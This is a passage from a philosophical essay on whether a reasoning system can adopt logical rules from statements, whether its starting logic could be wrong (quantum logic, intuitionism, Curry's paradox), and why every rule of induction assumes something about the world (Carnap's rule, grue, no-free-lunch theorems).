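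Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that the problem affects very few changes of logic. They imagine someone who never infers from "this piece of paper is white" that something is white. We tell this person that if a predicate holds of a thing, then something satisfies the predicate. The person substitutes "white" and "this piece of paper" into this general pattern and applies modus ponens to conclude that something is white. Their recipe for adopting a rule therefore requires only applying modus ponens and substituting particular expressions into a pattern, which are also the two things that the interpreter does. They think that anyone who speaks a language can already make such substitutions, since a person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" also understands "Martin kisses Sam".

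Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, works through a similar case using Padró's definition of adoption. Carrie can use universal instantiation and modus ponens but has never inferred "P or Q" from P. She accepts the principle that for any x and y, if you accept x, you should accept "x or y". By this principle, if she accepts "My name is Carrie", she should accept "My name is Carrie or 0 = 1". She accepts the first sentence, so she accepts the second. She has adopted the principle because accepting it led her to infer in a new way. Fiore concludes that Kripke's argument does not show that we cannot revise our logic by accepting principles and drawing their consequences, even if a few principles cannot be adopted.

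Most real proposals for changing logic also remove rules rather than add them. Intuitionists, for example, give up the law that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true. Cohnitz and Nicolai say that dropping a rule does not involve adopting one, so the adoption problem does not arise. There is also little room for additions. In the classical logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", adding any general pattern that is not already provable makes every statement provable.

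Nava thinks this doesn't take the argument seriously enough. If we need modus ponens and instantiation to learn any rule from a statement, a reasoner who gave up either could no longer learn new rules this way. This would be a serious accident for a system that can delete its own rules. Nava answers that restricted versions of the basic rules are enough for learning others.

Fiore's character Barry starts with a restricted version of universal instantiation. He instantiates universal statements only if they are about statements, so he will infer from "all contradictions are false" that a particular contradiction is false, but he won't infer from "all ravens are black" that this raven is black. The principle of universal instantiation is itself about statements, so when he accepts it, he can apply it to "all ravens are black" and conclude that this raven is black. By Padró's definition he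 has not adopted the principle, because he had already made some inferences of that kind. Fiore calls this weak adoption, and argues that it is the better notion for asking whether people can change how they reason.

Fiore's notion is clearly more useful to a designer. Suppose that the program's memory also contains the lines "all(apple, fruit)" and "apple(apple7)". The interpreter can do nothing with them, because neither contains an arrow. Then we add a rule for writing "G(a)" from "all(F, G)" and "F(a)". If the interpreter can match two lines at once and substitute predicates as well as objects for letters, it now writes "fruit(apple7)". It was already instantiating, but only in lines with arrows, and the added rule extended this to a new class of sentences.

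Fiore admits he has no general account of which principles are adoptable. The boundary is easier to find for a program. The rules it cannot acquire from a statement are the ones its interpreter needs to apply statements, and these may differ between interpreters.

### Boghossian and Wright's version

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think that the original argument fails but that a better one can replace it. They reject premise 2. If following a rule always meant inferring from a statement of it, and every inference meant following a rule, then each inference would require another one first, and nobody could ever finish one. So anyone who thinks we can adopt rules of inference must allow that a rule sometimes guides us directly. Their example is a tennis player who decides to approach the net after her first serve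 and stay back after her second. She can act on this policy throughout a match without inferring each time what it requires. They also question the step to 4, because it assumes that Harry must be able to instantiate before he hears the principle, when hearing it might give him the principle and the ability together.

Their own version concerns what Harry understands by "all". He has some grasp of the word, since he can look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate, but he doesn't understand it as allowing him to infer an instance from a universal statement. The principle we offer him, "all universal statements imply each of their instances", itself contains "all". If he reads the word in his own sense, the principle gives him no basis for concluding anything about a particular statement. If his sense of "all" did allow that inference, he would be discovering something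 he was already committed to, not adopting a new rule.

The same difficulty arises for any logical word that we cannot explain without using it. We can define "all" in terms of "not" and "there is", since "everything is F" means "there is nothing that is not F", but then we have to explain those words instead. This seems to me the stronger argument, because it does not depend on a theory of how rules guide people. It also fits the program well, because an interpreter that has no procedure for the symbol "all" cannot use a sentence that explains "all" by means of "all".

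Boghossian and Wright argue that some form of instantiation and some form of modus ponens will survive any revision. Suppose we decide to trust modus ponens only when P meets some condition. We then have a new rule that lets us conclude Q from P, "if P, then Q" and the fact that P meets the condition. This rule holds whenever its conditions are met, so applying it still means fitting a general rule to a case and detaching the conclusion. Nava holds that the learning process requires no particular minimum version of the basic rules. The two claims seem compatible, since a reasoner may be able to do without any given version of modus ponens as long as it has another.

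### Training instead of telling

Devitt and Roberts accept that Harry can't get from the principle to the practice by reasoning, but they deny that he has to. They argue that inferring is a skill, and that psychologists distinguish knowing facts about a skill from having it. Someone who reads a description of the Fosbury Flop, the backwards high-jump technique, can't do it yet, but can learn it by practicing the instructions in the description.

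They first considered whether Harry could train himself, and found that he could not. The principle tells him to "infer an instance from a universal statement you believe". If he does this at random moments, he will draw many conclusions about things that don't interest him. He needs to do it when he wants to know about a particular thing, so the instruction has to become "if you want to know about x, and you believe that x is an F and that all Fs are G, infer that x is G". This instruction is both general and conditional, so following it takes something very close to the inferences that Harry lacks.

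A coach can solve this problem for Harry. The coach waits until Harry believes that all the animals in the film talk and that Alex is one of them, and wants to know about Alex. The coach then says, "Infer that Alex talks." After many such exercises on different subjects, Harry makes this kind of inference unprompted. Devitt and Roberts count this as adoption because accepting the principle led Harry to hire the coach.

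Padró's definition excludes this case, since she requires that Harry's acceptance of the principle be the sole reason and explanation for his new practice. Devitt and Roberts reply that by this standard nobody could learn any skill from a description of it. They are right about skills, but Harry's habit comes mostly from the coach's training. He would have acquired the same habit by obeying the coach without ever hearing of the principle, so his acceptance of it explains why he sought the training but not how the training succeeded.

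Nava gives the stated rule a larger role. A beginner at chess works out each knight's move from the stated rule, using inferences she can already make, and after enough repetition she sees the possible moves in a single step. Nava says that the beginner has the rule only then, and that adoption is the whole process leading up to it. Someone who took a pill that rewired his brain to use a new rule would have acquired the rule without adopting it. This is a convincing description of how people learn most rules. But to work through the slow stage for a basic rule, the learner must already have restricted versions of it. Barry could therefore improve this way, but a Harry who has no version at all could not learn the rule this way.

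### What a designer has to install

Devitt and Roberts call it "boring" that surgery or a bump on the head could change someone's logic, and Boghossian and Wright see no philosophical problem in people slipping into a new practice without thinking about it. Comparable methods are normal in computing. A programmer can rewrite an interpreter, and training can adjust a neural network until it draws new kinds of conclusions. The adoption problem only prevents a system from acquiring a basic rule by being told it, so it is no obstacle to either method.

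When a system's rules are written into its code, telling it that a rule is wrong does not change the rule. For example, if a user told NARS, in its own language, that its formula for deduction was wrong, it would store that as a new belief and keep using the old formula.

This gives YKY some support. A system that learns from statements needs an interpreter before it reads the first one, and that interpreter must already perform at least a narrow form of instantiation and modus ponens. But this is far less than the full set of rules he wanted to hardwire, and it justifies only installing the rules at the start, not making them permanent. A program can write a new interpreter into memory and have the processor switch to it, because the processor embodies enough rules to keep the machine running in the meantime. Pearson's proposal also remains viable, since his programs change by overwriting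 one another, which doesn't depend on drawing conclusions from statements.

A system that learns only by training doesn't have to start with any rule of deduction. It does need a procedure that changes it in response to examples, and it can't learn its first such procedure from examples. Similarly, Devitt and Roberts note that Harry's coach could not teach him unless he already understood the instruction to infer something, as opposed to merely associating one sentence with another.

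An interpreter needs modus ponens to apply a statement, but it does not need rules of induction. If it could do arithmetic, it could read Wang's induction rule from a line of memory, including the formula for confidence and the value of 1 for k. The system could then change k to 10 itself by replacing that line, if it had a rule for when to do so. Wang put his rule of induction in the code, but Carroll's regress did not require him to.

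## Could the logic a system starts with turn out to be wrong?

A system that learns from statements has to start with some form of modus ponens and instantiation, but needing a rule does not make it correct. Most programmers who give a system rules of deduction choose classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics textbooks, where every statement is either true or false but not both. Philosophers, mathematicians and physicists have proposed giving up several of its laws, in one case because of experiments.

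### Quine on revising logic

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argues that we test our beliefs against experience only as a group. Suppose a system believes that every apple dropped on stone bruises and that somebody dropped this apple on stone, but its camera shows no bruise. The system has to change something, but the observation does not determine what. It could give up either belief, decide that the camera is faulty, or give up the rule it used to infer a bruise from the two beliefs. Quine counts logical laws as "simply certain further statements of the system", and he concludes that "no statement is immune to revision".

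Quine's example of a change to logic was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true. He saw no difference in principle between this and Kepler's astronomy replacing Ptolemy's. But he also held that we can keep any statement, whatever we observe, if we change enough of the others, so on his view experience can give us a reason to change our logic but can never force us to.

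Quine later seemed to take some of this back. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), he wrote of the logician who rejects a classical law that "when he tries to deny the doctrine he only changes the subject". If somebody applied all the usual laws of "and" to "or", and all those of "or" to "and", we would conclude that he had swapped the two words. Similarly, Quine thought that anyone who accepts a statement of the form "P and not P" has changed the meaning of "not".

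Bryant argues in *Resolving Quine's Conflict* (2017) that the two positions are compatible. Quine added that a person who rejects excluded middle is giving up classical negation, or the classical "or", and "may have his reasons". So changing the subject can be sensible. But if new rules give "not" a new meaning in a program, every stored sentence that contains "not" also changes meaning, and the program may no longer have grounds for believing it.

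### Putnam's quantum example

Hilary Putnam tried to show that physics had already given us such a reason. *Is logic empirical?* (Putnam, 1985; first published in 1968) starts from Euclid's geometry, whose "necessary" truths turned out to be false of the space we live in. Putnam argued that the same could happen to logic.

The simplest example uses the spin of an electron. A physicist can measure spin along any direction and always gets one of two results, up or down. Take three claims:

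- p: the spin is up along x
- q: the spin is up along z
- r: the spin is down along z

Let p be the claim that an electron's spin is "up" along x, q the claim that it is "up" along z, and r the claim that it is "down" along z. If p is true, a measurement along z gives "up" half the time and "down" half the time. Quantum mechanics represents the electron's state as an arrow and each claim as a line through the arrow's starting point. A claim is true if the arrow lies along its line. The lines for q and r are at right angles, and the line for p runs halfway between them.

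In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed treating combinations of these lines as logical combinations of the claims. "A and B" is the overlap of A and B. "A or B" is their span, the smallest flat space that contains both. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The span of the lines for q and r is the whole plane, so "q or r" is true in every state.
2. The overlap of p's line with the whole plane is p's line, so "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to p.
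3. The lines for p and q meet only at the starting point, where an arrow would have no length and so would not be a state. "p and q" is therefore impossible, and so is "p and r".
4. The span of two impossibilities contains no state either, so "(p and q) or (p and r)" is impossible.

The distributive law of classical logic makes the statements in steps 2 and 4 equivalent. But the statement in step 2 is true of every electron whose spin is up along x, and the one in step 4 is never true.

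Putnam concluded that the distributive law is not valid in general. "Logic is as empirical as geometry", he wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory*. He also hoped to dissolve the measurement problem, the problem of explaining how a measurement, itself a physical process, produces a definite result when the state before it made neither result certain. Putnam wanted to say that the measurement finds a value that was already there. Since "q or r" is always true, the electron always has a spin along z. Rejecting the distributive law prevents the further conclusion that the electron has a definite spin along both x and z, which quantum mechanics rules out. *How to Think Quantum-Logically*, Putnam's 1974 paper, applies the same reasoning to a particle named Oscar, which has a position and has a momentum although no statement that gives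 both is ever true.

### Why most people kept classical logic

The example depends on what "or" means. In the ordinary sense, "q or r" is true only if q is true or r is true. When the spin is up along x, the arrow lies on neither line, so the ordinary "q or r" is not true. Neither side of the distributive law is then true, so the law still holds. In *The Labyrinth of Quantum Theory*, Maudlin (2018) uses separate symbols, ⊔ for the span and ∨ for the ordinary "or". We can then say that q ⊔ r is true and q ∨ r is not, without giving up any classical law. Putnam needed ⊔ to replace ∨, but Maudlin sees no reason not to have both.

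The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common reading that makes the failure unremarkable. If p, q and r are claims about measurement results, their odd structure arises because physicists cannot make all the measurements at once, and implies nothing about logic itself.

The new logic also did not explain what Putnam wanted it to. He argued that classical logic makes a wrong prediction about electrons passing through a barrier with two slits. He used the patterns that appear with each slit open alone to derive that opening both would produce their average, but stripes appear instead. Maudlin replies that no logic could give this prediction, because results with one slit open do not imply anything about what happens with two. Putnam also never derived the stripes from quantum logic. By contrast, the change of geometry in general relativity did explain a known oddity in Mercury's orbit.

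Putnam's account of measurement also had problems. Bacciagaluppi (1993), in *Critique of Putnam's Quantum Logic*, considers a physicist who measures a particle's spin along one axis, then along a second at right angles to it, then along the first again. The third result often differs from the first. If every measurement reveals an existing value, the second measurement must have changed the value along the first axis. Putnam accepted this and said that it followed from the logic. Bacciagaluppi shows that when two particles are linked, measuring one must then be able to change the other's values, however far away it is. Theories that add hidden values to quantum mechanics have the same unwelcome feature, and Putnam had claimed that his theory was not one of them.

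Gardner (1971) argued that the paradoxes might be resolved without changing logic, and Maudlin offers the alternative of pilot-wave theory, in which a wave guides particles that always have positions. Putnam eventually gave up his proposal, concluding in 1994 that quantum logic was "unworkable". He therefore left it out of a survey of interpretations of quantum mechanics that he wrote forty years after his first paper on the subject.

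The idea still has some defenders. In *Is logic empirical?*, Bacciagaluppi (2013) finds that in the pilot-wave theory quantum logic can only be used alongside classical logic. In the many-worlds interpretation, where every possible result of a measurement occurs, he thinks one can argue that the classical connectives emerge from the quantum ones. Whether physics gives us any reason to change our logic would then depend on which interpretation is right, and physicists have not agreed on one.

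Even a genuine counterexample would not settle which law to drop. Cook argues in *Logic, Counterexamples, and Translation* (2018) that the best way to translate an English sentence into symbols depends on the logic we are using. In response to Putnam's example, we could drop the distributive law or move to a different logic in which the sentences no longer translate into an instance of that law. A system that deleted the rule it had just used whenever an inference failed could therefore delete the wrong one.

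### Excluded middle

Intuitionists, a school of mathematicians and logicians, reject excluded middle because they hold that asserting a mathematical statement means claiming to have a proof of it. This reason doesn't depend on experiments. Bacciagaluppi describes a simple interpretation of their logic that Andrei Kolmogorov gave in the early 1930s. Each statement stands for solving a task, and "not P" stands for showing that nobody can solve it. "P or not P" then means that we can either solve the task or show that it is impossible, and for many tasks we can do neither.

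A short proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational illustrates what intuitionists object to. Let s be √2 raised to the power √2. If s is rational, it is an example. If s is irrational, then s raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals √2 squared, which is 2. By excluded middle, s is either rational or irrational, so an example exists. Intuitionists don't accept this as a proof that an example exists, because it doesn't establish which of the two numbers is one. Mathematicians have shown by other means that s is irrational.

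This matters to a designer even if classical logic is true. A system that has to find a route, a password or a working design gains little from a proof that shows only that one exists, whereas an intuitionistic proof also provides a way to construct it. In the terms of the first section, excluded middle is not final for a system that needs to produce examples. A designer can use intuitionistic logic for those tasks and classical logic for the rest.

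### Curry's paradox

The more serious trouble comes from rules that intuitionists accept too. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then 0 = 1". The logician Haskell Curry found that sentences like this lead to the following argument:

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then things are as C states: if C is true, then 0 = 1.
3. From 1 and 2, by modus ponens, 0 = 1.
4. We reached 0 = 1 by supposing that C is true. So, without supposing anything, if C is true, then 0 = 1.
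5. This is exactly what C states, so C is true.
6. From 4 and 5, by modus ponens, 0 = 1.

Any other sentence could replace "0 = 1", so a system that accepts all six steps can prove anything. A user could trigger such a proof by typing C into a system that reads English.

The usual remedy, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, is to forbid a language to describe the truth of its own sentences, so that nobody can write C in it. The system then needs a second language to talk about truth in the first, a third to talk about truth in the second, and so on. This is awkward for a system that learns rules from statements, because those statements often mention truth.

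Fairbank and Hlobil mention two more radical positions. Some logicians hold that the validity of an inference depends on how many times a premise appears, and the argument above uses the supposition in step 1 twice, once to get to step 2 and again in step 3. Advocates of a system called the Logic of Paradox reject modus ponens, so even the rule an interpreter most needs is in doubt, at least in its unrestricted form. Tarski's remedy seems the safest choice for a designer because it leaves the everyday rules of deduction unchanged, but no experiment could show that it is the right one.

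### Choosing a logic with a logic

Anyone who compares these remedies has to reason about them, so they already need a logic. Philosophers call this the background-logic problem. It is separate from the adoption problem, which arises only after someone chooses a remedy.

Quantum logic, which drops the distributive law, is an example. *Distribution can be Dropped* (2024) discusses the objection that nobody can argue against this law without using it. One reply, which the paper takes from the philosopher Arthur Fine, is that the law that fails and the law people rely on are different laws with the same name. This answers the objection, but it also suggests, as Maudlin does, that the ordinary law was never in doubt. In *Quantum logic and logical schizophrenia*, a lecture abstract, the speaker instead holds that a quantum logician may reason classically in familiar cases, and that the question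 of which logic is true is one of them. The distributive law does hold among claims that physicists can test together.

The circularity of using a logic to evaluate itself is less damaging when the result counts against the logic. Curry's argument uses only steps that an ordinary reasoner accepts, so its absurd conclusion is a problem by that reasoner's own standards. We learn much less when a logic can be used to justify itself, because a rule that allowed us to infer anything from anything could also be used to justify itself.

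Quine proposed comparing logics the way scientists compare theories. Bryant lists Quine's standards, which include simplicity, familiarity, convenience and disturbing our other beliefs as little as possible. These standards can conflict. For example, mathematicians accept the extra machinery of irrational numbers because it makes calculation simpler. Quine thought that classical logic did best overall, but Bryant notes that Quine did not explain how to weigh one standard against another.

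The main objection is that the scoring depends on the logic of whoever does it. A classical logician treats a contradiction as fatal to a theory, while an advocate of the Logic of Paradox can accept some contradictions as true and will give the same theory a better score. If Cook is right that translating the evidence depends on the logic, the evidence isn't neutral either. Bryant answers that rival logics overlap, and that their supporters can compare them using the shared part or a neutral language. This works for some questions. Two logicians who disagree about excluded middle can still agree that a given line follows from earlier ones by a listed rule, but they may disagree about whether the result is a reason to reject the logic. A designer who wants a system to choose its own logic must therefore give it a scoring method, and that method will favour some logics over others.

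### What follows and what to believe

Most surprises do not require a new logic. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman distinguished implication, a relation between statements, from reasoning, which changes what somebody believes. Modus ponens concerns implication. When the system looks at the dropped apple and finds no bruise, modus ponens shows only that the two premises and the observation can't all be true. The system may drop a premise rather than believe the apple is bruised.

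The minimal interpreter in the previous section did not make this distinction. It applied modus ponens and also followed a policy of believing every conclusion it reached, so it would store "this apple is bruised" next to the camera's report that the apple is not bruised. Classical logic makes this much worse, because a contradiction implies every statement. From "the apple is bruised", the system can infer "the apple is bruised or 0 = 1", and since the apple is not bruised, it can then infer that 0 = 1.

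Believing every conclusion that follows from existing beliefs would be a bad policy even without contradictions. "This apple is red" implies "this apple is red or green", "this apple is red or it is Tuesday" and endless others, which would soon fill any memory.

A designer who fixes the rules of deduction must therefore also decide which conclusions the system should draw and which beliefs it should drop when they conflict. NARS distributes the error across the chain of beliefs that led to the failed conclusion. A second system might drop whichever premise had the least evidence behind it, and a third might look for the best explanation of the missing bruise, such as a layer of moss on the stone. All three use the same modus ponens. This supports YKY's position, since a false conclusion is rarely a reason to revise deduction when one of the premises is doubtful. But fixing deduction also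 settles less of the system's behaviour than he hoped.

### Stating many logics in one framework

A designer who does not want to commit to one logic can fix something smaller, called a logical framework, and enter each logic into it as a list of rules. Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs that Lawrence Paulson began developing in the 1980s, works this way. Its built-in part has only a basic "if … then", a basic "for every" and equality. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" are entered as data. Isabelle's library includes a version of intuitionistic logic and turns it into classical logic by adding one rule, which lets us conclude P if P follows from "not P". By contrast, Lean, another proof checker, has a single, much richer logic built in.

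With a framework like Isabelle's, a system could keep several logics in memory, see what each proves from the same premises, and switch between them without changing any code. Its rules would remain open to change, as Pearson wants, while its core would be small and fixed, as YKY wants.

That core still assumes instantiation and modus ponens, which the framework, like the minimal interpreter, needs to apply a stated rule. People can enter a logic whose own "if" does not obey modus ponens, because the framework's "if" is a separate symbol, but they can't remove modus ponens from the framework.

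Isabelle's treatment of premises is easier to overlook. Its core keeps each premise available until the end of the argument and lets us use it as often as we like. Suppose we enter the usual rule for reasoning by cases: if C follows from A, and C also follows from B, then C follows from "A or B". Now take p and "q or r" as premises. In the first case we have q, and p is still available, so we get "p and q". In the second case we get "p and r". Either way, "(p and q) or (p and r)" follows, so we have proved the distributive law without entering it as a rule.

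To state quantum logic, we have to keep p from being used in the two cases. We can do this by writing the rules about statements of the form "B follows from A", so that each line lists its own premise and the framework supplies no others. Logics that count how many times a premise is used need similar treatment. The framework can express all these logics, but those that treat premises as it does are much easier to encode.

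The framework also assumes that a proof is a finite arrangement of symbols and that a machine can always check whether a step fits a rule. It does not check whether the rules are sound. If someone enters a rule that lets any statement follow from any other, the framework will apply it correctly and accept a proof that 0 = 1.

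## Why does every rule of induction make assumptions about the world?

A designer who is unsure which logic is right can fix a small deductive core and enter the remaining rules as data. Induction is harder to handle this way. Its conclusions go beyond the premises, so how often they turn out true depends on the world as well as on the rule.

### Hume's problem

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason we have to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. In *An Enquiry concerning the Human Understanding*, he divided everything people can enquire into between relations of ideas, such as the truths of arithmetic, and matters of fact. A defence of induction must therefore appeal to one or the other, and he argued that both approaches fail.

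To defend induction deductively, we would have to show that its failure involves a contradiction, but we can imagine without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. To defend it inductively, we would argue that it will keep working because it has worked so far. But this argument is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it assumes what it should prove.

Hume's argument also applies to the weaker claim that induction will probably work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, read it as showing that we can suppose without contradiction that induction's conclusions are not even likely to be right, as well as that induction can fail.

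The circularity matters because bad rules can pass the same test. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, John Norton repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of the rule "if most A's so far have not been B, conclude that the next A will be B". This rule usually gives wrong answers. But if we apply it to its own record, we find that most of its uses so far have not succeeded, and we conclude that the next one will. A system that judged its rule of induction only by that same rule might therefore keep a bad one.

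Programming the system to expect observed patterns to continue is not enough to determine what it should predict.

### Grue

In the mid-twentieth century, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time T, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The pattern "some A's are B's, so all A's are B's" therefore supports both the conclusion that all emeralds are green and the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, which conflict over any emerald that no one examines before T.

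Wang's induction rule does not choose between "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" either. An emerald that is both green and grue gives both statements the same truth value, because the rule uses only the position of the shared term.

We can't dismiss "grue" as artificial because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on which words are basic. If a system's basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before T and green otherwise, it has to define "green" as "grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise". We also can't forbid all predicates that mention a time, because a system that has seen maple leaves only in summer would do well to project "green before October and red afterwards".

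Quine answered that we should generalise only about natural kinds, and that "green" picks one out while "grue" does not. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, objects that nobody has a general account of natural kinds, and that scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories. The list of natural kinds therefore changes when the theories do. Pearson's view that inference and representation are inseparable is correct at least here, since "continue the pattern" means nothing until someone chooses which predicates to project.

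### Carnap's rule

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the most sustained attempt to build a logic of induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he spent most of his time on it from 1942 until he died in 1970. Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Universal Prediction* that Carnap believed a machine could often calculate how strongly given observations support a given hypothesis. He did not expect a machine to invent scientific theories. He replied to Goodman that the designer must first choose the right basic predicates.

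Suppose that a system has made n observations, that each belongs to one of k kinds, and that n_i of them belong to kind i. Carnap's rule gives the probability that the next observation will be of kind i as:

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The rule works as if the system had already made λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds. The larger λ is, the more real observations it takes to outweigh them. If all ten apples seen so far are red and the only other possible colour is green, the probability that the next apple is red is 11/12 when λ is 2, but only 2/3 when λ is 20. When λ is 0, a single red apple makes the system certain that the next will be red. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 1/2 whatever the system has seen.

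Carnap first proposed a single rule, with λ equal to k, which he reached by giving equal probabilities to certain classes of sequences. He wasn't confident that this symmetry justified the rule, and in 1952 he presented a continuum of rules, one for each value of λ, so anyone using his otherwise fixed logic of induction has to choose λ.

NARS contains the same rule in another form. Wang's formula for the expectation of a statement, c(f − 1/2) + 1/2, equals the positive evidence plus half his "personality parameter", divided by the total evidence plus that parameter. This is Carnap's rule for two kinds, with Wang's parameter in place of λ.

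### A pattern that the rule cannot learn

Suppose a system watches a signal that alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0. After 100 observations it has seen 50 of each. With λ = k = 2, it calculates the probability that the next digit is 0 as (50 + 1)/(100 + 2), or exactly 1/2, even though the pattern is obvious by then. Changing λ doesn't help, because (50 + λ/2)/(100 + λ) is 1/2 for every λ. After 101 observations the system does slightly worse than guessing, because it has seen one more 0 than 1 and so gives 0 the higher probability, but the next digit is 1.

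The same formula succeeds on the same data if we count transitions instead of individual digits. The hundredth digit was a 1, and a 0 followed each of the 49 earlier 1s, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is (49 + 1)/(49 + 2) = 50/51, or about 98 percent.

Counting transitions also misses some patterns. In the sequence 00110011…, a 1 is followed by another 1 about as often as by a 0. The 101st digit is a 0, but after the first 100 digits the transition rule gives this a probability of only (24 + 1)/(49 + 2), or about 49 percent. If we instead count what follows each pair of digits, the probability rises to 25/26.

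We could keep lengthening the stretch of digits the system looks back on, but this slows learning. Ten binary digits can form 1,024 different stretches, so after 100 observations the system would have no data for most of them. If the signal were a biased coin, the system would have found the bias much sooner by simple counting.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to answer Hume by arguing that if any method of prediction works, induction will. His rule is to assume that an observed frequency will persist. For the alternating signal, this rule gives the correct frequency, 1/2, but cannot predict individual digits, while the rule "predict the opposite of the last digit" is always right.

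### Exchangeability

Carnap's rule fails here because it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends only on how many observations of each kind it contains, not their order. With λ = k = 2, the rule gives 0101 a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/30 and 0011 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/30.

To find the probability that the next digit is 0, we divide the probability of the sequence so far followed by a 0 by the probability of the sequence so far. Under an exchangeable rule, neither number depends on the order of the digits so far, so the prediction doesn't either. The rule must therefore make the same prediction after 100 alternating digits as after a random jumble of 50 zeros and 50 ones. More data cannot correct this, because after updating, the rule is still exchangeable over the digits to come.

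Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains how the rule follows from a few postulates. With three or more kinds, it is enough to assume the following (treating the kinds alike then gives each an equal share of λ):

- Every finite sequence has some positive probability.
- Sequences are exchangeable.
- The probability of a kind depends only on how often it has appeared and on the total number of observations.
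- The observations are not independent, since otherwise the system would learn nothing from them.

None of these postulates mentions the world, but the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what the second one amounts to. If an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is exchangeable, the probability of any particular n digits containing h ones is

∫ p^h (1 − p)^(n − h) dμ(p)

Here p is the bias of a coin, and μ is a prior over the possible biases. Someone with exchangeable beliefs therefore reasons as if a coin of unknown bias produced the digits. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates an advantage of this with ravens. After enough observations, such a person must expect their confidence that the next raven is black to be close to the actual share of black ravens. But unlike coin tosses, each digit in the alternating signal depends on the one before it.

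In his early work, Carnap thought reason required anyone with no evidence about order to assume exchangeability. De Finetti considered exchangeability a personal judgement based on knowledge of the situation. He seems to be right, at least for a designer. Having no evidence that order matters is different from having evidence that it doesn't, and a system that confuses the two can never learn whether order matters. De Finetti also studied weaker assumptions, including Markov exchangeability, which allows each outcome to depend on the one before it and underlies the rule that counts transitions.

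A designer could install both rules with equal weight and update the weights by Bayes' theorem. After ten alternating digits, the odds would favour the transition rule by 46 to 1. This mixture handles the two patterns the designer thought of, but it still fails on 00110011…. As Sterkenburg (2026) describes in *Solomonoff Induction*, Ray Solomonoff proposed extending such a mixture to every computable pattern, although Putnam had argued that no computable method can learn them all.

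### The no-free-lunch theorems

Pearson used the no-free-lunch theorems against YKY. A small case can prove the main idea. Suppose apples differ only in colour (red or green) and texture (firm or soft), which makes four types, and every apple of a given type tastes the same. A system tastes three of the types and has to predict the taste of the fourth.

| Type of apple | Tasted? | World 1 | World 2 |
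|---|---|---|---|
| red, firm | yes | sweet | sweet |
| red, soft | yes | sweet | sweet |
| green, firm | yes | sour | sour |
| green, soft | no | sweet | sour |

Both worlds agree with everything the system has tasted. A learner that goes by colour predicts "sour", which is right only in World 2, while a learner that does the opposite is right only in World 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four types, and they form eight such pairs, one for each possible result of the three tastings. Any learner is right in exactly one world of each pair. Averaged over all 16 worlds, every learner is therefore right half the time, including one that ignores the data.

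The same argument works with more types of apple and more untasted ones. David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, concluded that standard learning methods have no more formal justification than their opposites. For example, cross-validation tests several learners on data they haven't seen and keeps the best. On his view, we have no formal reason to prefer it to a procedure that keeps the worst.

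But the proof counts all 16 worlds equally, which is itself an assumption. Carnap considered and rejected it when he examined a rule that gives every sequence of the same length the same probability. Under that rule, each possible next digit always has probability 1/2, so a system that uses it never learns anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier reply to Wolpert that a uniform distribution of this kind describes a random universe "in which learning is impossible". We should expect all learners to perform equally in such a universe.

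A modest departure from equal probabilities changes the result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that colour alone determines taste, in which case the four ways it could do so are equally likely. Otherwise, all 16 worlds are equally likely. The learner that goes by colour is now right three quarters of the time, and its opposite only a quarter.

Wolpert anticipated this reply. He argued that as many non-uniform distributions favour one learner as favour its rival, and that anyone who uses a learner must show that the world favours theirs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he is again assuming equal weights, this time for distributions, and that he must justify that assumption too. They doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to possible learning situations.

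A weaker result holds without averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. World 1 is such a situation for the learner that goes by colour. This result counts against YKY's suggestion that the system's way of generalising might be good enough. It may be good enough for the problems the system meets, but the designer can't judge that without knowing something about those problems.

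### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems undermine standard learning methods less than people suppose, because many of these methods take a second input besides the data, called a model, which expresses the user's assumptions. For a Bayesian learner, the model is a prior. For empirical risk minimisation, one of the most common methods, it is a list of candidate rules, from which the method picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

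If the list contains N candidates and the n training examples are independent draws from the same source, this method's expected error rate is guaranteed to be at most √(ln N / 2n) above that of the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about 1.9 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most errors, has an expected error rate within the same margin of the worst candidate's. This is a good reason to prefer the first method when both use the same list, and it holds despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

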